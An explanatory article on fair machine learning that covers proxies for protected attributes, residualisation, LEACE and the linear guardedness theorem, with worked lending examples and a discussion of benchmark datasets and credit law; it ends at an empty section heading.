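# Removing group information from data with linear projections before training a classifier

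## Why deleting the group column is not enough

A lender that trains a classifier on past loans can delete the column that records each applicant's sex. The classifier may still treat men and women differently, because the remaining columns carry much of the same information. Suppose the lender keeps occupation and income, and nine in ten nurses in its files are women while nine in ten electricians are men. Guessing that a nurse is a woman would be right nine times out of ten. If men and women also differ in income, the two columns together reveal more than either does alone. If the classifier gives nurses lower scores, most of the applicants affected will be women, even if the lender did not intend this.

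In this example, sex is the protected attribute, which is the group membership that the features should not reveal. Occupation and income are proxies, meaning permitted features that carry information about the protected attribute. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that "fairness through unawareness", or ignoring protected attributes, fails because of such "redundant encodings". One remedy is to transform the remaining features before training with a linear map that removes the directions along which the groups differ.

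To measure how much the remaining columns reveal, an analyst can train a second classifier, called a probe or attacker, to predict the protected attribute from them. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained probes on several public datasets. The probes scored 0.93 for sex in Adult (US census data), 0.79 for age in German Credit (bank loans) and 0.69 for race in COMPAS (criminal defendants). The Adult score is probably due in good part to a family relationship column whose values include "husband" and "wife". In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained probes on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients. Those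 probes scored at most 0.65 for sex, and scored higher when the data included age and marital status than with financial columns alone. Leakage therefore ranges from slight to almost complete and has to be measured case by case.

A proxy in the data does not prove that a model discriminates. Navya and colleagues' default models passed the standard fairness tests, and the researchers conclude that the tests miss a hidden bias, but the models may instead have made little use of the leaked information. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) say that a model uses a proxy only if some quantity inside it is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. For example, a bank that lends in one mostly white and one mostly black postcode area could infer race from the postcode, even though its lending rule does not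 use race.

Proxies do the most damage when the training labels are already unfair. Ceccon and colleagues simulated this by relabelling positive cases from the disadvantaged group as negative in the training data, then testing on unaltered data. When they flipped every such label in Adult, the gap between men and women in the share of actual positives that the model recognised grew from 0.08 to 0.55. In COMPAS, which has weaker proxies, the gap between races hardly changed (0.17 before, 0.15 after). When they dropped the strongest proxies from Adult one at a time, the flipped labels widened the gap less. This is the best argument for removing group information, because a model can learn a prejudice against one group from its labels only if the features show who belongs to that group.

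Lending also provides a counterexample. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform whose underwriting model excludes race and gender. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers looked for the cause by training their own model on the same features, without race or gender. They found that group-blind underwriting overestimates women's risk and underestimates that of Black borrowers. Removing proxies for race and gender as well would not correct these errors. Adding race and gender to the model would correct them, but it would break US fair lending law.

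### Points, directions and projections

A person with d recorded features can be represented as a point x in d-dimensional space. For example, four loan applicants might each be described by two numbers, their income in tens of thousands of dollars and their job grade, in that order. The women are at (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the men are at (3, 3) and (5, 3). The mean of a group is its average point, which is (2, 1) for the women and (4, 3) for the men.

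Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, over everyone, of the product of the two quantities' deviations from their own averages. The protected attribute z is 0 for women and 1 for men. Income and job grade each have a covariance of 0.5 with z, so the cross-covariance between the features and the protected attribute is (0.5, 0.5). This points in the same direction as the difference between the group means, (2, 2), because with two groups the cross-covariance always equals that difference multiplied by the two groups' shares of the population, here ½ × ½.

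A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights define a direction in space, and the threshold is a position along it. With weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 5, the women score 2 and 4 and the men score 6 and 8, so the classifier identifies everyone's sex correctly without a sex column.

A projection P is a linear map that gives the same result whether it is applied once or twice. For example, flattening a cloud of points in a room straight down onto the floor removes each point's height and keeps its position in the other two directions. Flattening it again changes nothing. The kernel of this projection is the vertical direction, which it removes, and its range is the floor, where all the results lie.

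The direction to delete need not be one of the original axes. For the four applicants it is the rising diagonal, from the women at the lower left to the men at the upper right. Slide each point parallel to that diagonal until it meets the line through the origin that crosses it at a right angle. In numbers,

P(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ − x₂)/2, (x₂ − x₁)/2).

The women land on (0, 0) and (1, −1), and so do the men. Everyone's two coordinates add up to zero, so the classifier with weights (1, 1) gives all four the same score. This projection is orthogonal because it moves each point to the nearest point on the target line. An oblique projection could instead slide each point along the same diagonal to (x₁ − x₂, 0) on the horizontal axis, which would delete the same direction but move the points further.

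The example makes the method look better than it is. The projection makes the distributions for women and men identical only because one group is a shifted copy of the other, whereas real groups also differ in spread and shape. The projection also removes the sum of income and job grade, which might have helped to predict repayment.

### Three places to intervene

Changing the data before training is one of three common strategies. The second is to constrain the training itself, for instance by limiting the covariance between a logistic regression's predictions and the protected attribute. The third is to adjust the trained model's decisions without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting a separate threshold for each group, sometimes with randomization. Their method requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision, which is a problem in US lending, where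 the law bars lenders from collecting that information. A projection like the one above requires group labels only during fitting.

Changing the data is attractive because any later model can use the result. In *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019) used one set of transformed features with five kinds of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. An organisation can also clean a dataset once and pass it to teams without knowing which models they will use.

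The same separation is the weakness of the approach, since nobody controls the later model. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee fair predictions from every model. A non-linear model can pick up differences between groups in spread or shape that a linear projection leaves in place, and an analyst can add a column that reintroduces a proxy for group membership.

With neural networks, "before training" can mean before training only the last layer. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) take a trained network, project its embeddings (the vectors of numbers it uses to represent each text), and retrain only the final linear layer on the projected embeddings.

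### Measuring differences between groups

Whether an intervention has worked depends on how we measure its effect. The invented counts below show a lender's decisions on 100 men and 100 women, and whether each applicant would have repaid a loan.

| | Would repay: approved | Would repay: refused | Would default: approved | Would default: refused | Approval rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
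|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Women | 24 | 16 | 18 | 42 | 42% | 60% | 30% |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups. The lender fails this test because its approval rates for men and women differ by 18 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. The lender approves 80% of men who would repay and 60% of women who would repay, a gap of 20 points. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender's false positive rates are equal, but it still fails equalized odds because its true positive rates differ.

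These standards can conflict. If the lender approved eight more of the women who would repay, it would satisfy equalized odds, but it would still approve 60% of men and only 50% of women, because more of the men in this example would repay. If it instead approved 18 more of the women who would default, it would reach demographic parity without changing the gap in true positive rates. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity because it permits careless approvals in one group and rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their actual outcomes. Their own two criteria always allow a perfect predictor, but they treat the recorded outcome y as correct, which is a serious assumption where the records are biased.

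For tasks with many classes, such as predicting a person's profession, Ravfogel and colleagues compute the true positive rate gap for each profession and combine the gaps into a single number by taking their root mean square. They also warn that removing linear information about a group may accompany better scores on fairness measures but does not guarantee them.

### Origins

The idea of repairing the data's representation goes back to Zemel and colleagues (2013), who proposed learning a new version of the features that keeps as much of the original as possible while meeting demographic parity. Their method became a standard baseline, according to *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021).

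Linear projection entered the field through word embeddings. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues extracted the main directions from the differences between the vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she", then set the components of neutral words along those directions to zero. Gonen and Goldberg reported in 2019 that this hid the bias more than it removed it. Ravfogel and colleagues responded by learning the directions from labelled data instead of choosing word pairs by hand. Work by He and colleagues had meanwhile applied projection to tabular data, making each column uncorrelated with the protected attribute.

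### The datasets and their flaws

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Outcome y | Protected attribute z |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 | good or bad credit | age or sex |
| COMPAS | several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 | new arrest within two years | race |
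| Adult | 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey | income above $50,000 | sex, race or age |
| Bias in Bios | about 393,000 short biographies from the web | one of 28 professions | gender |
| CelebA | about 200,000 photographs of celebrities | a visible trait, such as hair colour | sex |

Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are the most popular tables and have the best-documented faults. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit in the fairness papers they surveyed. German Credit is unsuitable for work on sex because one code in its combined column for sex and marital status covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the applicants' sex. Fabris and colleagues call experiments that claim to do so "noisy at best". The experiments by He and colleagues are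 among those that used gender as the protected attribute in German Credit. Results that use age are not affected.

Adult's weak point is its income threshold of $50,000. In 1994, that was the 76th percentile of US incomes, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Nearly all the women and Black people in the data fall below it, so a model can be right about them by predicting "low" almost every time. Ding and colleagues found that a standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women, although models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups. When they rebuilt the data with other thresholds, reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000, so results on Adult are likely to understate how much accuracy is lost by making a model fair.

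The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial risk score for defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica investigated in 2016. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year observation rule to people who were not arrested again but not to those who were. As a result, the dataset contains 998 too many repeat offenders, and its two-year recidivism rate is 45.1% instead of the corrected 36.2%. The error barely changes true and false positive rates, so it affects comparisons of equalized odds less than results that depend on the overall recidivism rate.

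Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that the COMPAS labels record arrests rather than offences, and that police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct. The criminal histories used as features are distorted in the same way. A classifier with equal true positive rates on COMPAS is equally good at predicting arrest in each group, but it may perform quite differently at predicting actual reoffending.

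## Removing group correlations from a table of features

The simplest way to remove group information from a table is to adjust each column so that it is uncorrelated with the protected attribute. Statisticians do this by residualisation, which means regressing each feature on the protected attribute and keeping only the part that the regression does not explain. He et al. turned this into a general-purpose tool for fair machine learning in 2019 and published a conference version, *A geometric solution to fair representations*, in 2020.

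### The procedure

In the earlier example of four loan applicants, each person was a point and each feature was an axis. He et al. instead treat each column of the table as a vector with one entry per person. In a table of 1,000 people, every feature and the protected attribute are therefore vectors in a 1,000-dimensional space. The procedure has four steps.

1. Centre every column by subtracting its average, so that its entries add up to zero.
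2. Build an orthonormal basis for the protected columns. This is a set of vectors of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span the same space as the protected columns. With one protected attribute, it is enough to divide its column by its length. With several, the Gram–Schmidt process takes the columns in turn, subtracts from each its components along the basis vectors already built, and rescales the remainder to length 1.
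3. For each feature, add up its components along the basis vectors. The sum is the feature's projection onto the protected columns, which is the part of it that a linear regression on the protected attributes would predict.
4. Subtract this projection from the feature and keep the remainder.

If the basis vectors are p₁ to pₖ, the new column is

r = x − (p₁p₁ᵀ + … + pₖpₖᵀ)x.

An attribute with several categories, such as race, is represented by columns of zeros and ones, one fewer than the number of categories. After the last step, each feature has the same average in every category. He et al. processed 45,000 rows and 103 features of the Adult dataset in under 200 milliseconds.

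In a small example, two women earn $20,000 and $40,000, and two men earn $60,000 and $80,000. Their centred incomes, in tens of thousands of dollars, are x = (−3, −1, 1, 3). Coding women as −1 and men as 1 gives z = (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is already centred. The slope of the regression of x on z is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the sum of the squares of z, or 8/4 = 2. The projection of x onto z is therefore 2z = (−2, −2, 2, 2), and subtracting it from x leaves r = (−1, 1, −1, 1).

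Each person's entry in the projection is their group's average income minus the overall average. With a single attribute and two groups, residualising therefore replaces each person's income with its difference from their group's average. The woman on $20,000 and the man on $60,000 get the same value because each earns $10,000 less than their group's average.

This is the smallest change to x that removes its correlation with z. The correlation between two centred columns is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths, which is the cosine of the angle between them. In the example, income and sex have a correlation of 8/(√20 × 2) = 0.89, or an angle of about 27 degrees. Uncorrelated columns are at right angles. All the columns at right angles to z form a flat subspace, and the procedure projects x perpendicularly onto it. By Pythagoras' theorem, every other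 column in that subspace is further from x. The projection also makes the smallest possible angle with x, so no other column uncorrelated with z is more strongly correlated with x.

The closest uncorrelated version of a feature can still differ greatly from the original. If a feature has a correlation of ρ with the protected attribute, its new version has a correlation of √(1 − ρ²) with the old one, which is only 0.45 for the incomes above. He et al. report average correlations of 0.993 to 0.994 between new and old features on German Credit, COMPAS and Adult, and argue that the new features are therefore as easy to interpret as the originals. By the same formula, 0.993 corresponds to a feature whose correlation with the protected attribute was only about 0.12. The averages are high because most columns were only weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and the strongest proxies change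 much more.

### Partial removal

Full removal usually costs some accuracy, so He and colleagues add a strength parameter λ, which puts part of the projection back:

r(λ) = r + λ(x − r).

Setting λ = 0 removes the group correlation completely, and setting λ = 1 leaves the column unchanged. Values in between are easy to misread. Suppose a lender fits a linear regression on the income column alone to predict an outcome whose centred values for the four applicants are y = (−3, −3, 1, 5).

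| λ | Income column | Correlation with z | Weight on income | Gap between men's and women's average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−3, −1, 1, 3) | 0.89 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | 0.71 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | (−1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5) | 0.45 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Setting λ to 0.5 halves the income gap between the groups but lowers the correlation only from 0.89 to 0.71, because correlation is relative to the column's overall spread, which also shrinks. Halving the correlation requires a λ of 0.25. The regression also gives income more weight because the numbers are smaller, which restores part of the gap in the predictions. Anyone who uses partial removal should therefore choose λ by measuring the trained model's predictions.

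### Why linear regression keeps its coefficients

After full removal, a linear regression on the residualised features alone gives every feature the same coefficient as a regression on the original features together with the protected attribute. The predictions from the residualised features are also uncorrelated with the protected attribute. Econometricians know the result about coefficients as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. He et al. prove it by row reduction, but a proof using orthogonality is shorter.

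Write the first regression, with centred columns, as

y = b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + gz + e.

Least squares chooses the coefficients that put the error e at right angles to every column in the regression. Each feature is the sum of its residualised version and a multiple of z, so xⱼ = rⱼ + cⱼz. Substituting this gives

y = b₁r₁ + … + bₘrₘ + (g + b₁c₁ + … + bₘcₘ)z + e.

The column z is at right angles to every rⱼ by construction. The error e is too, because each rⱼ is a linear combination of xⱼ and z. The sum of the last two terms is therefore at right angles to every rⱼ, as the error in a regression on the residualised features alone must be. That regression therefore has coefficients b₁ to bₘ, which are unique as long as no residualised column is a linear combination of the others. Its predictions, b₁r₁ + … + bₘrₘ, are uncorrelated with z because every rⱼ is.

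For the four applicants, a regression of y on income alone gives income a weight of 1.4, while a regression on income and sex gives each a weight of 1. The extra 0.4 arises because income acts as a proxy for sex in the first regression. Residualising removes this extra weight and returns income's weight to 1.

The proof fails if z is only partly removed. The columns then still contain some of z, so the z term is no longer orthogonal to them and cannot be treated as part of the error. The coefficients absorb some of the z term, which is why the weight in the table rises to 2 before it falls to 1.

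A non-linear model can also violate demographic parity, even when the groups have equal average features. Logistic regression passes its weighted sum of features, the score, through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Suppose two women both score 1, and two men score −1 and 3. Both groups average 1, so the scores are uncorrelated with sex. The curve gives each woman a probability of 73%, but gives the men 27% and 95%, an average of 61%. If the lender approves everyone above 50%, both women get a loan but only one of the men does. He and colleagues found by experiment that the coefficients of logistic regression stay similar after residualising, but they have no proof, and the finding cannot extend to random forests, which have no coefficients.

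### The original experiments

He and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with two groups, two outcomes and two continuous features. A logistic regression on the original features was 87.0% accurate. One group made up 76.2% of the people predicted to have one outcome and 36.5% of those predicted to have the other. After full removal, these shares were 62.7% and 52.9%, and accuracy was 81.1%. The method thus closed about three quarters of the gap between the shares and lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. The remaining gap is consistent with the problem with thresholds just described.

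He and colleagues then used the German Credit dataset with sex as the protected attribute, COMPAS with race (African American or not) and Adult with age. For comparison, they ran logistic regressions with fairness constraints and a neural network trained to hide the protected attribute. They measured fairness by the correlation between predictions and the protected attribute, and by the difference in positive rates between groups. At a given level of fairness, models trained on residualised features were generally more accurate than the comparison methods. No single model was best in every case. On Adult, logistic regression could not reach perfect fairness even with the residualised features, and AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, came closer.

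A second comparison covers the German Credit and Adult datasets. The table below shows how accurately each method predicted the outcome and how accurately a second model could predict the protected attribute. For the residualised features, the second model took only the first model's predictions as input.

| Method | German Credit: outcome | German Credit: sex | Adult: outcome | Adult: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
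| Always guessing the larger class | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Five earlier neural-network methods | 0.73–0.78 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Residualised features, logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Residualised features, AdaBoost | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Residualised features, neural network | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Residualised features, random forest | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
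| Residualised features, support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The method predicted the outcome about as well as more complicated ones. The German Credit results are weak evidence that it hid people's sex. The dataset does not record sex properly, and, as He and colleagues explain, accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much larger than the other. For example, a dataset of 800 men and 200 women might include a trait that 60% of the women and 20% of the men have. Of the people with the trait, 120 would be women and 160 would be men, so the best guess would be "man" whether or not someone had the trait. A probe could then do no better than 80% accuracy, the same as guessing "man" every time, even though the trait is three times as common among women. AUROC, which does not depend on the sizes of the groups, would be 0.70 and would reveal the leak. In COMPAS, where the two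 groups are almost equal in size, the accuracy of guessing race rose clearly as the models became better at predicting the outcome.

The last two rows for Adult show that, even after full removal, the predictions of two non-linear models, the random forest and the support vector machine, still revealed people's age group more often than a constant guess would. A probe with access to all the features, rather than one prediction per person, would have had more information about each person.

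### Transforming a new person

A practical drawback of residualising is that the amount to subtract depends on the person's group, whereas the projection in the example with income and job grade applied the same rule to everyone's features. To transform a new applicant's income, the lender has to know the applicant's sex, because the formula adds $20,000 to a woman's income and subtracts $20,000 from a man's.

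The open-source Python library Fairlearn offers residualisation as a component called CorrelationRemover. It learns the slopes from training data and can then apply them to new data. The protected columns must be present both times, and the component drops them from its output. The correlation is exactly zero only in the data used to learn the slopes. A parameter called alpha sets the strength of removal, from 0, which leaves the data unchanged, to 1, which is full removal and the default. This is the reverse of the λ scale used by He and colleagues, so copying a λ of 0 from their paper into alpha removes nothing. According to Fairlearn's documentation, uncorrelated features may still depend on the protected attribute, and the component is recommended mainly for linear and generalised linear models, such as logistic regression.

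A lender that lacks new applicants' group labels could train a linear regression on residualised features and apply its coefficients to the applicants' unadjusted features. In the example, this would reduce the gap between men's and women's average predictions from 5.6 to 4. Income would no longer get extra weight as a proxy for sex, but the real difference in income between the groups would still affect the predictions.

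US credit law rules out the full adjustment for most protected attributes. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official text, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but not to the disadvantage of applicants aged 62 or over, so residualising on age would probably break the rule whenever it lowered such an applicant's score. The regulation now also states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its results. Amendments on this subject took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.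 Two non-profit organisations challenged the changes to Regulation B in federal court that October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group that represents them.

EU law is stricter about "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. Article 4a, added to the EU's AI Act in 2026, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data "exceptionally", and only as far as is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The EU extended this permission to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems, because their systems can be biased too. The safeguards include deleting the data once the bias has been corrected, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI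 has been published*. An organisation could meet that condition if it used the labels once to fit a fixed map, but could hardly do so if it needed them for every new applicant. For consumer loans, the EU's new credit rules also exclude special categories of data from the information used to assess creditworthiness. EU Monitor's page on *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) lists them as applying from 20 November 2026.

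### How residualising can reveal the group

Using the label also creates a technical risk, which EleutherAI describes in a blog post about a method it calls Oracle LEACE. The method residualises the features and then adds back their original averages. EleutherAI proves that this is the smallest change to the features, in average squared distance, that leaves them uncorrelated with the protected attribute, however the features are weighted when measuring distance. Zero correlation is also the condition for linear guardedness, so no linear classifier can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

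With two groups, coded 0 and 1, the formula is short:

x′ = x + (q − z)δ,

where q is the share of people in group 1 and δ is the difference between the groups' average features, group 1 minus group 0. If the groups are equal in size, each moves halfway towards the other. If group 1 makes up 80% of the data, its members move by a fifth of the difference and the members of group 0 by four fifths, so the minority's records change most.

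EleutherAI warns that the transformation can make the group easier to detect, because it uses the protected attribute z and can therefore add new information about z to the features. In its preliminary experiments, deep neural networks trained from scratch on the transformed data were often better at recovering z than networks trained on the original data.

Residualising a column of zeros and ones can make group membership easier to identify. Suppose 40% of women and 60% of men own a home, the groups are equal in size, and the column records owners as 1 and everyone else as 0. Residualising adds 0.1 to every woman's value and subtracts 0.1 from every man's. Both groups now average 0.5, as intended, but the women's values are all 0.1 or 1.1 and the men's are all −0.1 or 0.9. Someone guessing sex from this column could be right 60% of the time before the change and every time after it.

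A decision tree can exploit this pattern with a few thresholds, although a linear classifier cannot. Most columns in a table like Adult are of this kind once every occupation and marital status has its own column. This may partly explain why the random forest's predictions still revealed people's age group. It also undermines the main argument for removing group information, since a random forest trained on a residualised table can still learn a prejudice from unfair labels. The problem extends to embeddings. In experiments in 2026, residualising them increased leakage among people with the same outcome.

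EleutherAI therefore recommends Oracle LEACE mainly for the internal representations of a trained network with frozen weights, because such a network cannot learn to use the traces. For training new networks, it recommends ordinary LEACE, which applies the same map to everyone and needs labels only for fitting. A fixed map cannot add information about the group, since its output depends only on the input features. For tables, the same reasoning suggests using residualised features with linear models and avoiding them with trees and neural networks, unless a non-linear probe has first failed to predict the group from them.

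### Matching distributions and correcting non-linear models

Residualising equalises the groups' averages but leaves differences in spread and shape. In 2017, Johndrow and Lum proposed a more thorough method, which He and colleagues describe as changing each feature until its distribution is the same in every group. The method preserves ranks within each group, so a woman who earns more than 90% of women would have her income replaced by the one that exceeds 90% of all applicants' incomes. This also prevents decimals from revealing a person's group, as they did in the home-ownership example. The method still requires each new person's group, because ranks are calculated within groups.

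He and colleagues object that the method needs too much data. Each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups, so with ten attributes the analyst has to estimate distributions in 1,024 groups. Their own method needs only one column per attribute, but it saves data partly by ignoring combinations of attributes. Suppose white women and Black men earn more than average, and white men and Black women earn less by the same amount, with equal numbers in each group. Men and women have the same average income, and so do Black and white applicants. Income is therefore uncorrelated with both attributes, and residualising leaves it unchanged even though the four groups differ. Adding a protected column for the combination of race and sex would solve this, but covering every combination of ten attributes would take 1,023 columns.

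Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, extend the method to models that pass their scores through an S-shaped curve. They count the correction as successful if regressing the model's predictions on the protected attributes, with the same curve as the model, gives coefficients that are all zero. Residualised features can fail this test because they are uncorrelated with the protected attributes only before the curve is applied to the scores. The correction relies on how software fits such models, which is by a series of weighted linear regressions. Once the series has converged, the model behaves almost like the last regression, so orthogonal projection works again if it uses that regression's weights.

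The method was tried on embeddings of chest X-rays, which a model used to predict whether a patient had fluid around the lungs. The table shows how much each protected attribute influenced the predictions.

| Correction | Sex (male) | Age | Race (Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 2.237 | −0.483 |
| Ordinary residualisation | 0.014 | 0.453 | −0.117 |
| Generalised version | 0.001 | −0.011 | −0.001 |

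Ordinary residualisation removed about four fifths of the influence of age and three quarters of that of race, but the remaining influence of both was still statistically significant. After the generalised correction, none of the three influences was significant. However, this correction depends on the curve that the model uses, so a single cleaned dataset no longer works for every later model. The regression test also detects only one form of influence, so predictions that pass it can still differ between groups in other ways, such as a wider spread of risk scores in one group than in another.

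## The condition under which no linear classifier can detect the group

Unlike residualising, a fixed map changes each person's features by a rule that depends only on those features, so a lender needs group labels to fit the map but not to apply it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that such a map hides the group from every linear predictor if and only if it gives all the groups the same mean.

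### The theorem

A linear predictor of the protected attribute gives each person a score b + w·x, where w·x is the weighted sum of their features and b is a constant. A loss function assigns each score a penalty that depends on the person's actual group, and the expected loss is the average penalty over the population. The theorem applies to convex losses. A loss is convex if the penalty for a weighted average of two scores is never more than the same weighted average of their penalties. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. Cross-entropy uses the S-shaped logistic curve to turn the score into a probability for each group, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual group.

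A constant guess ignores the features and gives everyone the same score. If half the population are women, the best constant guess under cross-entropy is 50%, with a loss of −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693 per person. The features linearly guard the protected attribute if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

Belrose and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent, so that each implies the others:

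1. The features linearly guard the protected attribute.
2. Every group has the same mean.
3. Every feature has zero covariance with the protected attribute, coded as one column of zeros and ones per group.

Checking the first statement directly would mean trying every linear predictor with every convex loss. The other two require only a few averages.

### The proof

Equal means and zero covariance are two ways of writing the same thing. Let qⱼ be group j's share of the population, μⱼ its mean and μ the overall mean. The covariance between the features and the column for group j is

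E[x zⱼ] − E[x] E[zⱼ] = qⱼμⱼ − qⱼμ = qⱼ(μⱼ − μ).

Every group has some members, so this is zero exactly when μⱼ = μ.

The next part uses Jensen's inequality to show that equal means imply linear guardedness. The inequality extends the definition of convexity from two scores to any number, so the average penalty is at least the penalty for the average score.

1. Take any linear predictor and look at the women alone. They all belong to the same group, so their penalties depend only on their scores. By Jensen's inequality, their average penalty is at least the penalty for their average score.
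2. The score is linear, so the women's average score is the score of their mean point, b + w·μ₀. In the same way, the men's average score is b + w·μ₁.
3. If the two means are equal, so are these two average scores. Call their common value c.
4. The predictor's expected loss is therefore at least the loss from giving everyone the score c. But that is a constant guess, so the predictor cannot beat the best constant guess.

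With more groups, the first two steps of the argument are repeated for each one. As a numerical check, suppose two women have scores of −1 and 1 and two men have scores of −2 and 2, where a higher score means "more likely a man". Both groups average 0. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.813 for the women, 1.127 for the men and 0.970 overall. Giving everyone a score of 0, or a probability of 50%, lowers the overall loss to 0.693.

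It remains to show that linear guardedness implies equal means, and we only need cross-entropy loss to show this. With two groups, the best constant predictor has zero weights and gives everyone probability q of belonging to group 1, where q is that group's share of the population. If no linear predictor does better, a small change to any weight cannot reduce the expected loss, so the slope of that loss with respect to each weight must be zero.

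That slope is easy to calculate. When a person's score rises slightly, their cross-entropy changes at the rate p − z, the predicted probability minus the truth. When the weight on a feature rises slightly, their score changes in proportion to that feature. At the constant guess, p = q for everyone, so the slopes are

E[(q − z)x] = q E[x] − E[zx] = −Cov(x, z).

If a feature had a nonzero covariance with z, the predictor could beat the constant guess by raising that feature's weight slightly when the covariance is positive or lowering it when negative. Every covariance must therefore be zero, so the group means must be equal. With more than two groups, the predictor gives one score per group, and the same calculation applies to each group's column.

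Among the four loan applicants from the first example, income and job grade each have a covariance of 0.5 with sex, so raising both weights should reduce the cross-entropy. Weights of 0.1 on each, with b = −0.5, reduce it from 0.693 to 0.599.

Together, the two halves of the proof imply that if the best logistic regression cannot beat a constant guess, the group means are equal, and so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any other convex loss.

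### What a map must delete

If an analyst applies a linear map P to the features and adds a constant vector b, the new covariance with the protected attribute is

Cov(Px + b, z) = P Cov(x, z).

The constant makes no difference, so the transformed features guard z exactly when P maps the cross-covariance to zero, that is, when the kernel of P contains the cross-covariance.

For the four applicants, P must delete the rising diagonal, as both the orthogonal and the oblique projection in the first section do. The theorem specifies what a map must delete but not its range. LEACE uses a range that changes the features as little as possible.

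With two groups, the cross-covariance is a single vector, so removing one direction is enough. This holds even when men's and women's embeddings differ in hundreds of coordinates, because the difference between the two group means is still a single vector.

With k groups there are k such vectors. They add up to zero because each person belongs to exactly one group, so the k columns always add up to 1, a constant. At most k − 1 of the vectors are therefore independent, and the map has to remove at most k − 1 directions. For three age bands, it has to remove two directions, or only one if the three means lie on a straight line. If the table has just two features and the three means do not lie on a line, the map has to delete everything.

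Some older methods remove far more dimensions. The iterative method in *Null It Out* trains a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until a probe can no longer predict the group. Belrose and colleagues compared the two approaches on embeddings from Google's language model BERT, using 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, as the groups. Their map removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the iterative method removed 360, after which a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

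The number of rounds is also a poor measure of how many dimensions a network uses to represent a concept. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) constructed data in which one direction carries all the information about a label. Rewriting the data in different coordinates, without losing any information, changed the number of rounds from one to two.

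In practice, an analyst estimates the cross-covariance from a sample. The guarantee then holds for that sample but not necessarily for new data, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the measured difference between the group averages is typically off by about 4.5% of a standard deviation in each feature. Across an embedding's 768 uncorrelated features, these errors add up to a distance of about 1.2 standard deviations, so the map can leave a real difference between the groups. A logistic regression trained on the same sample will not find that difference, because the map has made a constant guess the best answer for that sample.

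### Equal average scores, unequal decisions

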